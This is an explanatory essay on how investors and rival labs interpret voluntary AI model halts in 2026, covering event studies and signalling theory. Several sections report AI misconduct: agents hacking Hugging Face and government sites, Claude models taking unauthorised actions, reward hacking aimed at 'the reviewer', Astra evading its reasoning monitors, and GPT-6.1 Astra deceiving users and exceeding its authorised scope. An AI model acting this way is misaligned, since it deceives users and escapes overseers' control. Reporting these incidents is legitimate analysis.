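# How markets and rivals interpret a frontier AI lab's voluntary halt of a model

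## What counts as a halt, and how is a market reaction measured?

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Investors, rivals and the public then had to decide whether the decision reflected caution, bad news about the technology, or a wish for publicity.

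A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A halt is any voluntary stop by one of these labs, such as pausing a training run, delaying, restricting or cancelling a release, or withdrawing a model that people already use. Carmakers, toy makers and drug companies have faced similar choices for decades, and economists have measured how investors reacted. They usually use an event study, which isolates the part of a share price change around an announcement that the general market does not explain.

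### Four kinds of halt

A training pause stops work on a model that has no customers yet, so it takes no product off sale. The lab loses time against its rivals and keeps paying for researchers and chips, though it can move the chips to other work. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused training for two weeks after its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders have to take the company's word for how long such a pause lasts, how much training it covers, and whether a technical fault would have forced a stop anyway.

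A lab that delays a release loses sales for as long as the delay lasts, and perhaps its lead, while one that releases a model only to selected customers loses part of those sales. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), for example, reports that OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded safety testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules. Unless a lab has already named a release date, outsiders cannot tell when the model would otherwise have appeared, and a safety delay looks the same to them as an ordinary engineering delay. OpenAI had set a public date in July 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a launch planned for the following week and gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely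 over safety concerns* (2025).

Cancellation costs the lab everything the model would have earned, minus whatever it can carry over into a successor. Outsiders can confirm that the model never came out, but they cannot test it to confirm the defect the lab describes. Cancellation is also hard to distinguish from delay. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was "scrapping" the GPT-6.1 release, while Beaumont (2026) called it a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. If a lab releases a close relative of the cancelled model under another name two months later, it has given up two months of sales.

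Withdrawing a model already in use is the easiest halt to verify, because customers lose access on a known day and those who used the model can judge for themselves whether the fault was there. Withdrawal also cuts off revenue the lab is already collecting and breaks whatever customers have built on the model. A lab cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep its parameters. The release that Altman postponed was of such a model, which OpenAI's head of research, Aidan Clark, said "can't be deprecated," or retired later.

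These differences affect which comparisons with other industries fit. A product recall resembles a withdrawal, because customers already have the goods. The halts that AI labs announced in 2026 mostly came before release, so they are more like a drug company stopping a trial.

### What "voluntary" means

In US recall law, a "voluntary" recall can follow pressure from the regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts a recall as voluntary when the company acts on its own initiative, and also when the agency has told the company that its product breaks the law and recommended a recall. Under the federal regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a recall still counts as "firm-initiated" after the agency has found a violation, provided that it has not specifically requested the recall. If a company refuses such a request, the policy in FindLaw's *§ 21.7.40 Recall policy* points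 to seizure of the goods or other court action, so a voluntary recall may be the less damaging way to lose the product.

The American car-safety regulator, NHTSA, distinguishes recalls it influenced from those it did not. Through 2019, it had influenced 2,688 of 14,791 recalls, or 18%, but these covered 344 million of the 679 million affected vehicles and parts, just over half. Influenced recalls were on average more than four times as large as the others. Companies therefore appear to act much more freely when researchers count recalls than when they count the vehicles and parts affected.

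To judge how voluntary an AI halt was, it helps to ask what would have happened to the lab had it carried on. No regulator ordered OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But since August 2026 the European Union has been able to inspect models due for release, restrict their access to its market and fine their makers, and a lab may stop to avoid these measures. Lawsuits can create similar pressure. A company that keeps selling a product after learning of a danger gives future plaintiffs a stronger case, so its lawyers may want a halt even if its managers do not.

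A recent accident puts the most pressure on a lab to pause, because it changes what customers, staff and politicians will tolerate. OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face hack. Beaumont reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September, just after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation.

A rough way to judge how freely a lab chose to halt is to look at what a rival did at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced a pause in some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough to continue. A leading lab could evidently keep working, but OpenAI had the Hugging Face affair to answer for, which weakens the comparison. "Voluntary" is best treated as a matter of degree, because even when nobody with legal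 authority orders a halt, the pressure behind it can range from slight to overwhelming.

### How an event study works

*Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) sets out the standard procedure for measuring a market reaction. It assumes that investors absorb public news quickly and price a share by the profits they expect. If so, a few days of prices can reveal a change in expected profit that would take years to show up in the accounts.

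The researcher first fixes the event date. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) stresses that this is the day the market first learns the news. Zeff's report on GPT-6.1 Astra is timed at 6:00 pm in New York on Monday 28 September, two hours after American exchanges close, so the event day for a share that trades in New York is Tuesday. Where the hour is uncertain, researchers usually use a two-day event window, the announcement day and the day after.

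The researcher next chooses an estimation window, a stretch of trading before the event used to estimate how the share normally behaves. MacKinlay suggests 120 days as one possibility and uses 250 in his own example. According to EventStudyTools, results change little with the window's length once it exceeds about 100 days. The window excludes the event itself, which would otherwise distort the benchmark it is compared with.

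From the estimation window the researcher fits the market model, a straight line relating the share's daily return to the market's:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β (beta) is the share's sensitivity to the market. A share with a β of 1.4 tends to rise 1.4% when the market rises 1%. α (alpha) is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move. A newly listed company has no trading history from which to estimate α and β, so researchers often set α to zero and β to one, which amounts to subtracting the market's return from the share's. MacKinlay advises against this shortcut unless there is no alternative.

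The abnormal return on a given day is the actual return minus the expected return. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window. The researcher then runs a significance test to see whether a movement of that size could easily be chance. To do this, the researcher takes the standard deviation of the share's unexplained daily movements in the estimation window, multiplies it by the square root of the number of days in the event window, and divides the cumulative abnormal return by the result. If the event had no effect, a ratio beyond plus or minus 1.96 would occur only about one time in twenty.

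All the numbers in this example are invented. A listed lab worth $200 billion announces a halt. Over the previous 250 trading days, its α was 0.05%, its β was 1.4, and its unexplained daily movements had a standard deviation of 2%.

| Invented example | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement day | −0.50% | −0.65% | −4.00% | −3.35% |
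| Day after | +1.00% | +1.45% | +0.50% | −0.95% |
| Cumulative | | | | −4.30% |

The share rose on the second day, but its abnormal return was negative because a share so sensitive to the market should have risen more. The cumulative abnormal return of −4.30% corresponds to a loss of $8.6 billion, which is the best estimate of the halt's effect. The standard deviation over two days is 2% × √2, or 2.83%, so the ratio is −4.30 ÷ 2.83 = −1.52. Its magnitude is below 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the data do not rule out that the halt had no effect.

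A larger sample can detect a small reaction, as MacKinlay's own example shows. He took 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 Dow Jones companies and sorted them by whether profits beat or missed analysts' forecasts. The 238 disappointing reports brought an average abnormal return of only −0.68% on the day of the announcement. The ratio was −6.93, far larger than chance would be likely to produce, because averaging over so many announcements cancelled most of the noise.

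### What a price fall can and cannot show

Even if the fall in share price is real, it combines several judgements. Investors subtract the direct cost of the halt in lost sales, repairs and idle staff. They also lower their opinion of the product, which now appears more dangerous or less finished than they had thought. Their opinion of the firm could rise or fall, because a halt may suggest that its managers catch problems early or that they let a problem grow.

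Evidence from product recalls suggests that the direct cost of a recall is often the smaller part of a company's loss. In a preliminary draft of *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2013) examined 816 American recalls from 2006 to 2010 and found an average abnormal return of −1.72% over eleven days, roughly $286 million per company. They note that earlier research had found losses far above the cost of replacing or repairing the goods, with damaged reputation and lawsuits probably accounting for the rest.

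An event study measures only the combined effect of a halt on the share price. In another invented example, a halt's direct cost lowers the share price by 1%, its bad news about the product lowers it by 3%, and its good news about the managers raises it by 2%, for a total fall of 2%. A halt with a direct cost of 2% that teaches investors nothing produces the same fall, although investors rewarded restraint only in the first case. To separate these effects, researchers need many events that differ in a known respect, such as recalls before and after the first reported injury. They can then test whether that difference is associated with a smaller or larger fall.

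Market reactions to product recalls seem to depend heavily on circumstances. *Product Recall*, a review of the marketing literature by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, lists returns from −17.36% to +6.06%. It leaves open whether the positive reactions are real or result from the design of the studies. It also notes that scholars have interpreted recalls as signals of low quality, acts of social responsibility and plain disclosures of bad news, and a share price can reflect all three at once.

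Share prices also respond only to surprise. If a lab would be worth 100 if it released its model and 90 if it halted, and investors already think a halt is 60% likely, its shares trade at 94. Announcing the halt lowers them to 90, a fall of about 4%, although the halt costs the company 10% of its value. A small reaction may mean that the halt cost the company little, or that investors expected it.

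The method measures what shareholders expect to earn, so it reflects harm to the public only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it through damages, regulation or lost customers. A halt that prevented a disaster whose victims could never have sued might greatly benefit the public and still cost shareholders money. The change in share price is therefore not evidence of whether the halt was a mistake or made anyone safer.

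### Leakage, overlapping news and small samples

News often reaches some investors before the announcement. In MacKinlay's earnings example, companies with good results gained an abnormal 1.00% over the twenty trading days beforehand, slightly more than the 0.97% they gained on the day itself. A short event window misses that early movement. But early movement can have causes other than leaked news. In *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) re-examined shares about to join the S&P 500 index. Many researchers had attributed these shares' rise before the announcement to traders buying early, but the rise disappeared once Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu accounted for shared influences that the usual model omits.

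Lengthening the window to catch leaks also lets in unrelated news, and sometimes even a single day is too long. Beaumont reported that on the Tuesday after OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington and Altman was due to open the company's annual developer conference. No statistical procedure can divide one day's price movement among those three events. Such coincidences tend to average out across hundreds of recalls, but not in a study of one company on one date. Brav and Heaton make this point in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation* to courts that expect experts to split a price fall neatly by cause.

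The main limit on what anyone can learn about AI halts is the small number of cases. MacKinlay calculated that if the true abnormal return is 2% and the standard deviation is 2%, the standard test has a 17% chance of detecting the effect with one event and a 99% chance with twenty. If the standard deviation doubles to 4%, as it may over several days or in a volatile market, the chance with one event drops to 8%. A finding of "no significant reaction" to one halt is therefore very weak evidence that the market didn't react.

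Even a statistically significant result may overstate the effect. With one event and a standard deviation of 2%, only a movement beyond about 3.9% is significant, so a true effect of 2% passes the test only when chance roughly doubles it. Brav and Heaton warn that, for this reason, the effects single-firm studies detect are too large on average. In *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies*, Gelbach, Helland and Klick propose comparing the event day with the company's own past abnormal returns instead of a theoretical bell curve. This makes the false-alarm rate more accurate, but it doesn't solve the problem of having only one event.

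The timing of a halt can also distort the measured reaction. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu find that the ordinary method is reliable over short windows when events fall at random times, but unreliable when they cluster in turbulent periods. They re-examine a well-known study of the 2008 financial crisis, which found that banks with ties to the incoming Treasury Secretary gained on the news of his nomination. Daily market returns exceeded 6% on several of the days studied. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu compared the connected firms with a portfolio of other shares that had tracked them closely beforehand, the gain disappeared. Studies of AI halts face the same problem because labs tend to announce halts soon after accidents, when investors are already uneasy about the whole industry.

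OpenAI had no listed shares when it halted its models in 2026, so researchers must use proxies, the shares of listed companies whose fortunes depend on it, such as its investor SoftBank or its computing suppliers Oracle and CoreWeave. The same news and market mood move all of these shares, so three that fall on the same day are not three independent observations. Proxies also dilute the effect. If a lab made up a fifth of a listed company's value (a hypothetical proportion), a 5% drop in the lab's value would lower the company's share price by 1%. By MacKinlay's figures, a study of a single event has an 8% chance of detecting a move of that size, even when the standard deviation is only 2%.

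## Which models have frontier labs halted, and for how long?

Before 2026, frontier labs rarely held a model back for safety reasons. From July to November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused or postponed training a total of four times, and OpenAI also slowed one release and cancelled another. Most of the evidence about these halts comes from the two companies, which disclosed some of them only after work had largely resumed.

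### Halts before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent paragraphs, but published only a small version. The company said it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages, reported no strong evidence of misuse, and published the full model that November.

Anthropic trained an early version of Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, saying it did not want to speed up the race to build more capable systems. It released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model in July 2025, and the company released it in August, less than a month later. Neither halt followed a security incident, and both ended in a release.

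### Claude Mythos and Anthropic's unannounced halts

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected partners. It wanted defenders to repair their systems before attackers had a tool of that strength. Axios reports that in June Anthropic released a safer version, which Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, called "deliberately more conservative." General customers therefore waited about two months for a more limited product. At the end of August some partners were still using Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its general releases.

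At least one of Anthropic's halts in 2026 was involuntary. The company disabled a new model after a White House security directive, according to a report linked in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

Anthropic also made two halts that outsiders knew nothing about at the time. It described them on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, while training Mythos Preview, its staff saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training rewards without doing the task. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic threw away three days of training, went back to a saved copy from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training tasks.

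In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for roughly a month. The freeze did not necessarily stop training. Engineers had been producing environments faster than the company could check them. During the freeze Anthropic flagged faults in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated those only after they were repaired. That month it also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

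Investors and rivals did not hear of either halt for at least four months, so they could not react sooner. Labs have probably made other unannounced halts, so a list of announced ones is likely to be incomplete. It may also over-represent halts that followed an incident, since incidents often prompt companies to publish accounts of their precautions.

### OpenAI slows Astra, August 2026

OpenAI's halts that summer had two causes. In July, its agents hacked Hugging Face during an internal test. In early August, the company's tests suggested that Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the July incident, might be dangerously good at hacking.

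The public heard about Astra first. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a goal.

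OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of its stricter security requirements, and promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. According to Axios, OpenAI's own framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. OpenAI had not named a release date, so the cost in lost sales is unknown.

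On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed a wider set of pauses. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed each project before letting it resume.

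It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks by trial and error and is rewarded for success. The company used the time to test and strengthen its research environments and to extend its monitoring. The pause applied to models in development, so customers kept the ones they already had.

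OpenAI's statement gives the length of this pause but not its start or end date. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places it in July, so the public probably learned of it after much or all of it was over.

Two other stops were still in force on 18 August. OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it trained at a smaller scale and looked for more evidence that its models behaved as intended. A significant number of Astra projects remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research.

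OpenAI gave both the hack and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. At a press briefing that day, it stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the hack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This is hard to accept for the two-week pause, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and served to harden the company's training systems. The claim is more plausible for the slowing of Astra, which a test result set off.

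### The restart and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after telling the public about the hold. It announced the restart on 1 September and said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It ended the halt anyway because it judged that its safeguards had become good enough, and it published test results to support that judgement. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking exercises with off-limits decoy targets. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

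OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations received the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the rollout with Anthropic's handling of Mythos and says early access was meant to let businesses fix weaknesses.

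OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra was better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which the company's monitors check for signs of misconduct, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI treated this as a trend to investigate and released the model anyway, so its standard for ending the halt allowed some measures of safety to get worse.

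The large run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so the hold on it delayed later models, while the slowdown announced on 7 August delayed GPT-6 Astra itself. Any estimate of how the August halts affected OpenAI has to include both delays, and the delay to later models would not show up in the 3 September release date.

### Anthropic discloses its own pause

On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training. It had reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

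Anthropic then stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The company told Axios it needed the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which models practise (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August both sets of tests and most reinforcement learning were running again. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them or engineers could finish an improved monitor.

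News reports made the pause sound broader than it was. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that the company "paused training of unreleased models for several weeks," but Anthropic says the pause applied only to higher-risk environments. The incidents also did not prompt the transfer of 150 engineers, which some coverage presented alongside the pause. That effort had started in April, and most of the teams had met their security targets by early summer.

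The disclosure shows that Anthropic stopped part of its own training during roughly the same weeks as OpenAI's August pause, which had looked like a choice that OpenAI's closest rival declined to make. The main difference between the labs in August was therefore what they told the public. OpenAI announced that it was slowing Astra as the slowdown began, while Anthropic described its pause when most of the work had resumed.

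Nolan reports that both companies had METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, review their incidents, and that OpenAI also brought in the research group Redwood Research. The reviews covered what the agents had done and why, not the length or scope of the pauses.

### OpenAI's second training pause, 25 September

OpenAI stopped training its latest models again on Friday 25 September. Condon reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI stopped after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), dates that incident to 20 September and says that OpenAI reported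 it in the same document that announced the pause. The September incident is probably the direct cause, although the disclosure about government websites must have added to the pressure.

According to the Beijing newspaper, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and any internal use of the latest models with tools, while ChatGPT and the service for outside developers ran normally. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the incident, which the company considered less serious than earlier ones. It still decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. This went further than its response in August, when it tightened security and then resumed the paused run.

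This time OpenAI gave a condition for resuming but no date. It said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. The federal government was not pressing for a stop. In the same week, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes."

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

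Three days later, on 28 September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff reports that the company had intended to launch it in October in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, as it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization," pressing on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. In a statement quoted by Beaumont, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and described a tension between its greater persistence and the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

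On 3 September OpenAI praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope. Its successor failed to do so 25 days later, which suggests that a lab cannot count on a safety improvement carrying over from one version to the next. The failure also makes OpenAI's stated reason for the halt somewhat more credible, since the company was admitting to a setback in an area it had just advertised as a strength. However, the evidence came from internal testing, and outsiders had no access to the model.

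No single security incident led to the cancellation, although it came during the second training pause and after a summer of incidents. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* says OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1, and Zeff reports that OpenAI would instead work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, so customers waited roughly a month longer for a new model than the October plan implied. The November release does not show when the September training pause ended, because a lab can release a model it trained largely before a pause.

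### Anthropic postpones its next model, 30 November

The most recent halt is Anthropic's. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the delay as at least six weeks, which would last until at least 11 January if it began with the announcement. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January," as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

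Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment and "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety." He said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. He did not propose stopping AI development, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable." He also announced an experimental rule for later models. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable.

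News organisations disagreed about what Anthropic had halted. Lotz and Ortutay describe a delay in training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also describes a paused release. The training account is more likely to be right, because Lotz names the exact stage. The difference affects estimates of the cost, because postponed pre-training affects sales only months later, and only if the lab fails to make up the time.

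Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement, so this was the first halt by either company while its own shares were trading. Anthropic's share price rose on the news, according to Nolan.

### The halts of 2026 in brief

The table lists the halts by start date or, if the lab has not given one, by probable starting month. "Outside check" means that someone outside the lab examined the model or the events behind the halt, or that the lab arranged for such an examination.

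| Date (2026) | Lab | What stopped | Duration | Prior incident? | Outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Mythos Preview training, rolled back | Three days of work lost | No | None reported |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to training environments | About a month | No | None reported |
| April | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About two months, then a safer version | No | Partners used the model |
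| July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Yes | Yes, of the incident |
| July or August | OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Yes | Yes, of the incident |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and release | 27 days to first release | No, a test result | Promised |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Yes | Planned, of the incidents |
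| 25 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of latest models | No end date given | Yes | None reported |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 came in November | No, internal tests | None reported |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of next model | At least six weeks | No | None reported |

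## When does the cost of a halt make it believable?

Amodei said that no security incident caused Anthropic's November postponement. Outsiders cannot check that, but they can ask what the delay cost the company and whether a lab with nothing to fix would have accepted the same cost. Economists call an act a costly signal if it shows that a firm has some quality because firms without that quality would find the act too expensive to imitate.

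The idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which explains how education could raise a person's wage even if it taught nothing useful. In Spence's example, employers cannot see which applicants will produce 2 and which only 1. A unit of education costs a less productive applicant 1 and a more productive applicant ½, perhaps because study comes more easily to them. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they do better to skip education and take the wage of 1. A more productive applicant studies, because doing so leaves them with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Employers then find that educated people do produce more, so they keep paying them more.

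Any requirement between 1 and 2 units sorts the applicants this way. If the requirement is below 1 unit, everybody studies, and if it is above 2, nobody does, so employers learn nothing from education. Economists call an outcome separating if different types act differently, and pooling if they act alike.

### A small model of a halt

Three quantities are enough to apply this to a lab. P is the profit the lab forgoes by halting. L is the loss it expects from releasing a dangerous model, through lawsuits, lost customers or government action. B is the benefit the lab gets from being thought careful because it halted.

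A lab with a safe model earns P if it releases and B if it halts, so it won't fake a halt if B is below P. A lab with a dangerous model earns P − L if it releases and B if it halts, so it halts if B + L exceeds P. The table shows four invented cases.

| P | L | B | Lab with a safe model | Lab with a dangerous model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 4 | Releases (10 against 4) | Halts (4 against 2) | Separating |
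| 10 | 8 | 12 | Halts (12 against 10) | Halts (12 against 2) | Pooling |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | Halts (4 against 3) | Halts (4 against −5) | Pooling |
| 15 | 8 | 4 | Releases (15 against 4) | Releases (7 against 4) | Pooling |

In the top row, a halt is fully believable. In the second, the reward for seeming careful is so large that a lab with a safe model halts too. In the third, the reward is back at 4, but halting gives up so little profit that a lab with a safe model still halts. The last row shows that a higher cost does not always make a halt more credible, because so much profit is at stake that no lab halts, even one with a dangerous model. If L is 8 and B is 4, a halt is informative only while P lies between 4 and 12.

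Both labs would give up the same P and gain the same B by halting. They act differently only because the lab with the dangerous model also avoids L. A careless lab may have a dangerous model and still release it, because it never looked for the danger or expects others to bear the harm, and so estimates L at near zero. A believable halt therefore shows both that the model is dangerous and that the lab recognized the danger and cared about it.

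The pooling in the second row probably would not last, because B is a reward for being believed. If every lab halts, the public has no reason to admire any of them for it. Suppose that half of all models are dangerous and that the reward of 12 shrinks in proportion to the share of halts that are genuine. Labs with safe models will then fake halts only until the reward falls to 10, the profit they give up by halting. At that point five halts in six are genuine, and one in five labs with a safe model is faking. A halt is still evidence that a model is dangerous, but weaker evidence than at B = 4.

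Experience can also change how the public interprets a halt. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which borrows from evolutionary game theory, treats a signal's meaning as emerging from how a community uses it. On that view, the sixth halt in a year may not persuade people as much as the first did.

### What raises the reward and lowers the cost

A coming share sale raises B because a company about to sell a large block of stock gains more than usual from a good reputation. In June 2026, when Anthropic's sale was already expected, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate customers' growing resistance to the price of AI. Anthropic was more exposed to this than most labs because it earned so much from businesses, which could switch to cheaper models. A reputation for caution might keep some of those customers, but a long halt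 might drive others away, so dependence on them can raise both B and P.

By this reasoning, Anthropic had more to gain from looking careful when it restricted Mythos in April than when it postponed training in November, after its shares had begun trading, though a listed company still cares about its share price. Timing is weak evidence of motive in any case. Even Tech Trenches' hostile commentary, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, concedes that "intentions are the one thing a timeline cannot show you."

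Hiring raises B if researchers who worry about safety prefer a lab they consider careful. Pending regulation also raises B because officials may go easier on a company that seems able to restrain itself.

P falls if the model is weak, if the lab lacks the computing power to serve it, or if a successor is nearly ready. Because GPT-6.2 followed in November, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI only about a month of extra sales from a better model, plus any customers who left for a rival. That is much less than the phrase "cancelled release" suggests, although OpenAI may not have known in September the successor would be ready so soon.

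On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Pouladian (2026) argued in *The Compute Confession* that the company lacked the computing power to run the model for everyone and had presented a hardware shortage as caution. If he was right, P was close to zero, because Anthropic could not have made the sales it gave up. The danger could still have been real, since a chip shortage does not make a model worse at hacking, but the lost sales would not be further evidence of it.

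### Why belief need not raise the share price

In the separating case, with P = 10, L = 8 and B = 4, a lab with a safe model releases it and is worth 10, while a lab with a dangerous one halts and is worth 4. If investors think the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, the shares trade at the average, 7, before the decision and fall 43%, to 4, on news of a halt. They fall even though investors believe the lab completely and give it full credit for its care, because investors have also learned that it has no safe product to sell. The halt is still the right choice for shareholders, since releasing the dangerous model would have left them with 2.

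As long as investors are unsure only about whether the model is safe, a fully believable halt must lower the lab's price, whatever the odds of safety. This is because a halt is fully believable only while the lab's value after a halt (B) is below its value after a safe release (P).

A halt can raise the lab's share price if investors already know about the danger. Suppose a hack has convinced them that the model is unsafe, and they think the lab is equally likely to carelessly release it anyway, which would leave the lab worth 2, or to halt, which would leave it worth 4. The shares trade at 3, and a halt raises them to 4. Halts that follow a public accident are therefore the most likely to please investors, even though the lab had the least choice about them.

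Competitors may also conclude that the lab is ahead of them, because dangerous abilities tend to appear in the most advanced models. Ding (2026) models this inference in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. A lab finds verifiable evidence of a hazard and decides whether to publish a warning, and a rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. The confirmed hazard makes speeding up riskier for the rival, but the thought of falling behind makes it more attractive. Ding's model concerns warnings rather than halts, but it is relevant to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, which was both.

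In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the labs with such evidence have reached an advanced stage, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance that a lab is advanced is at least 60%. Advanced labs lose more when a rival speeds up, so they warn less often. When a lab's return from warning is 4 units, 18% of the advanced labs warn, compared with 28% of the others. As a result, exactly 60% of the labs that warn are advanced, and the rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings. If the return rises to 7 units, more labs warn, but the rival speeds up after every warning, and accidents become slightly more likely than if labs could not warn.

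Ding notes that public records do not show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. One possible remedy, based on the model, is to give labs a way to warn defenders confidentially as well as publicly. In the example, the rival then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, because advanced labs no longer have to choose between warning publicly and staying silent.

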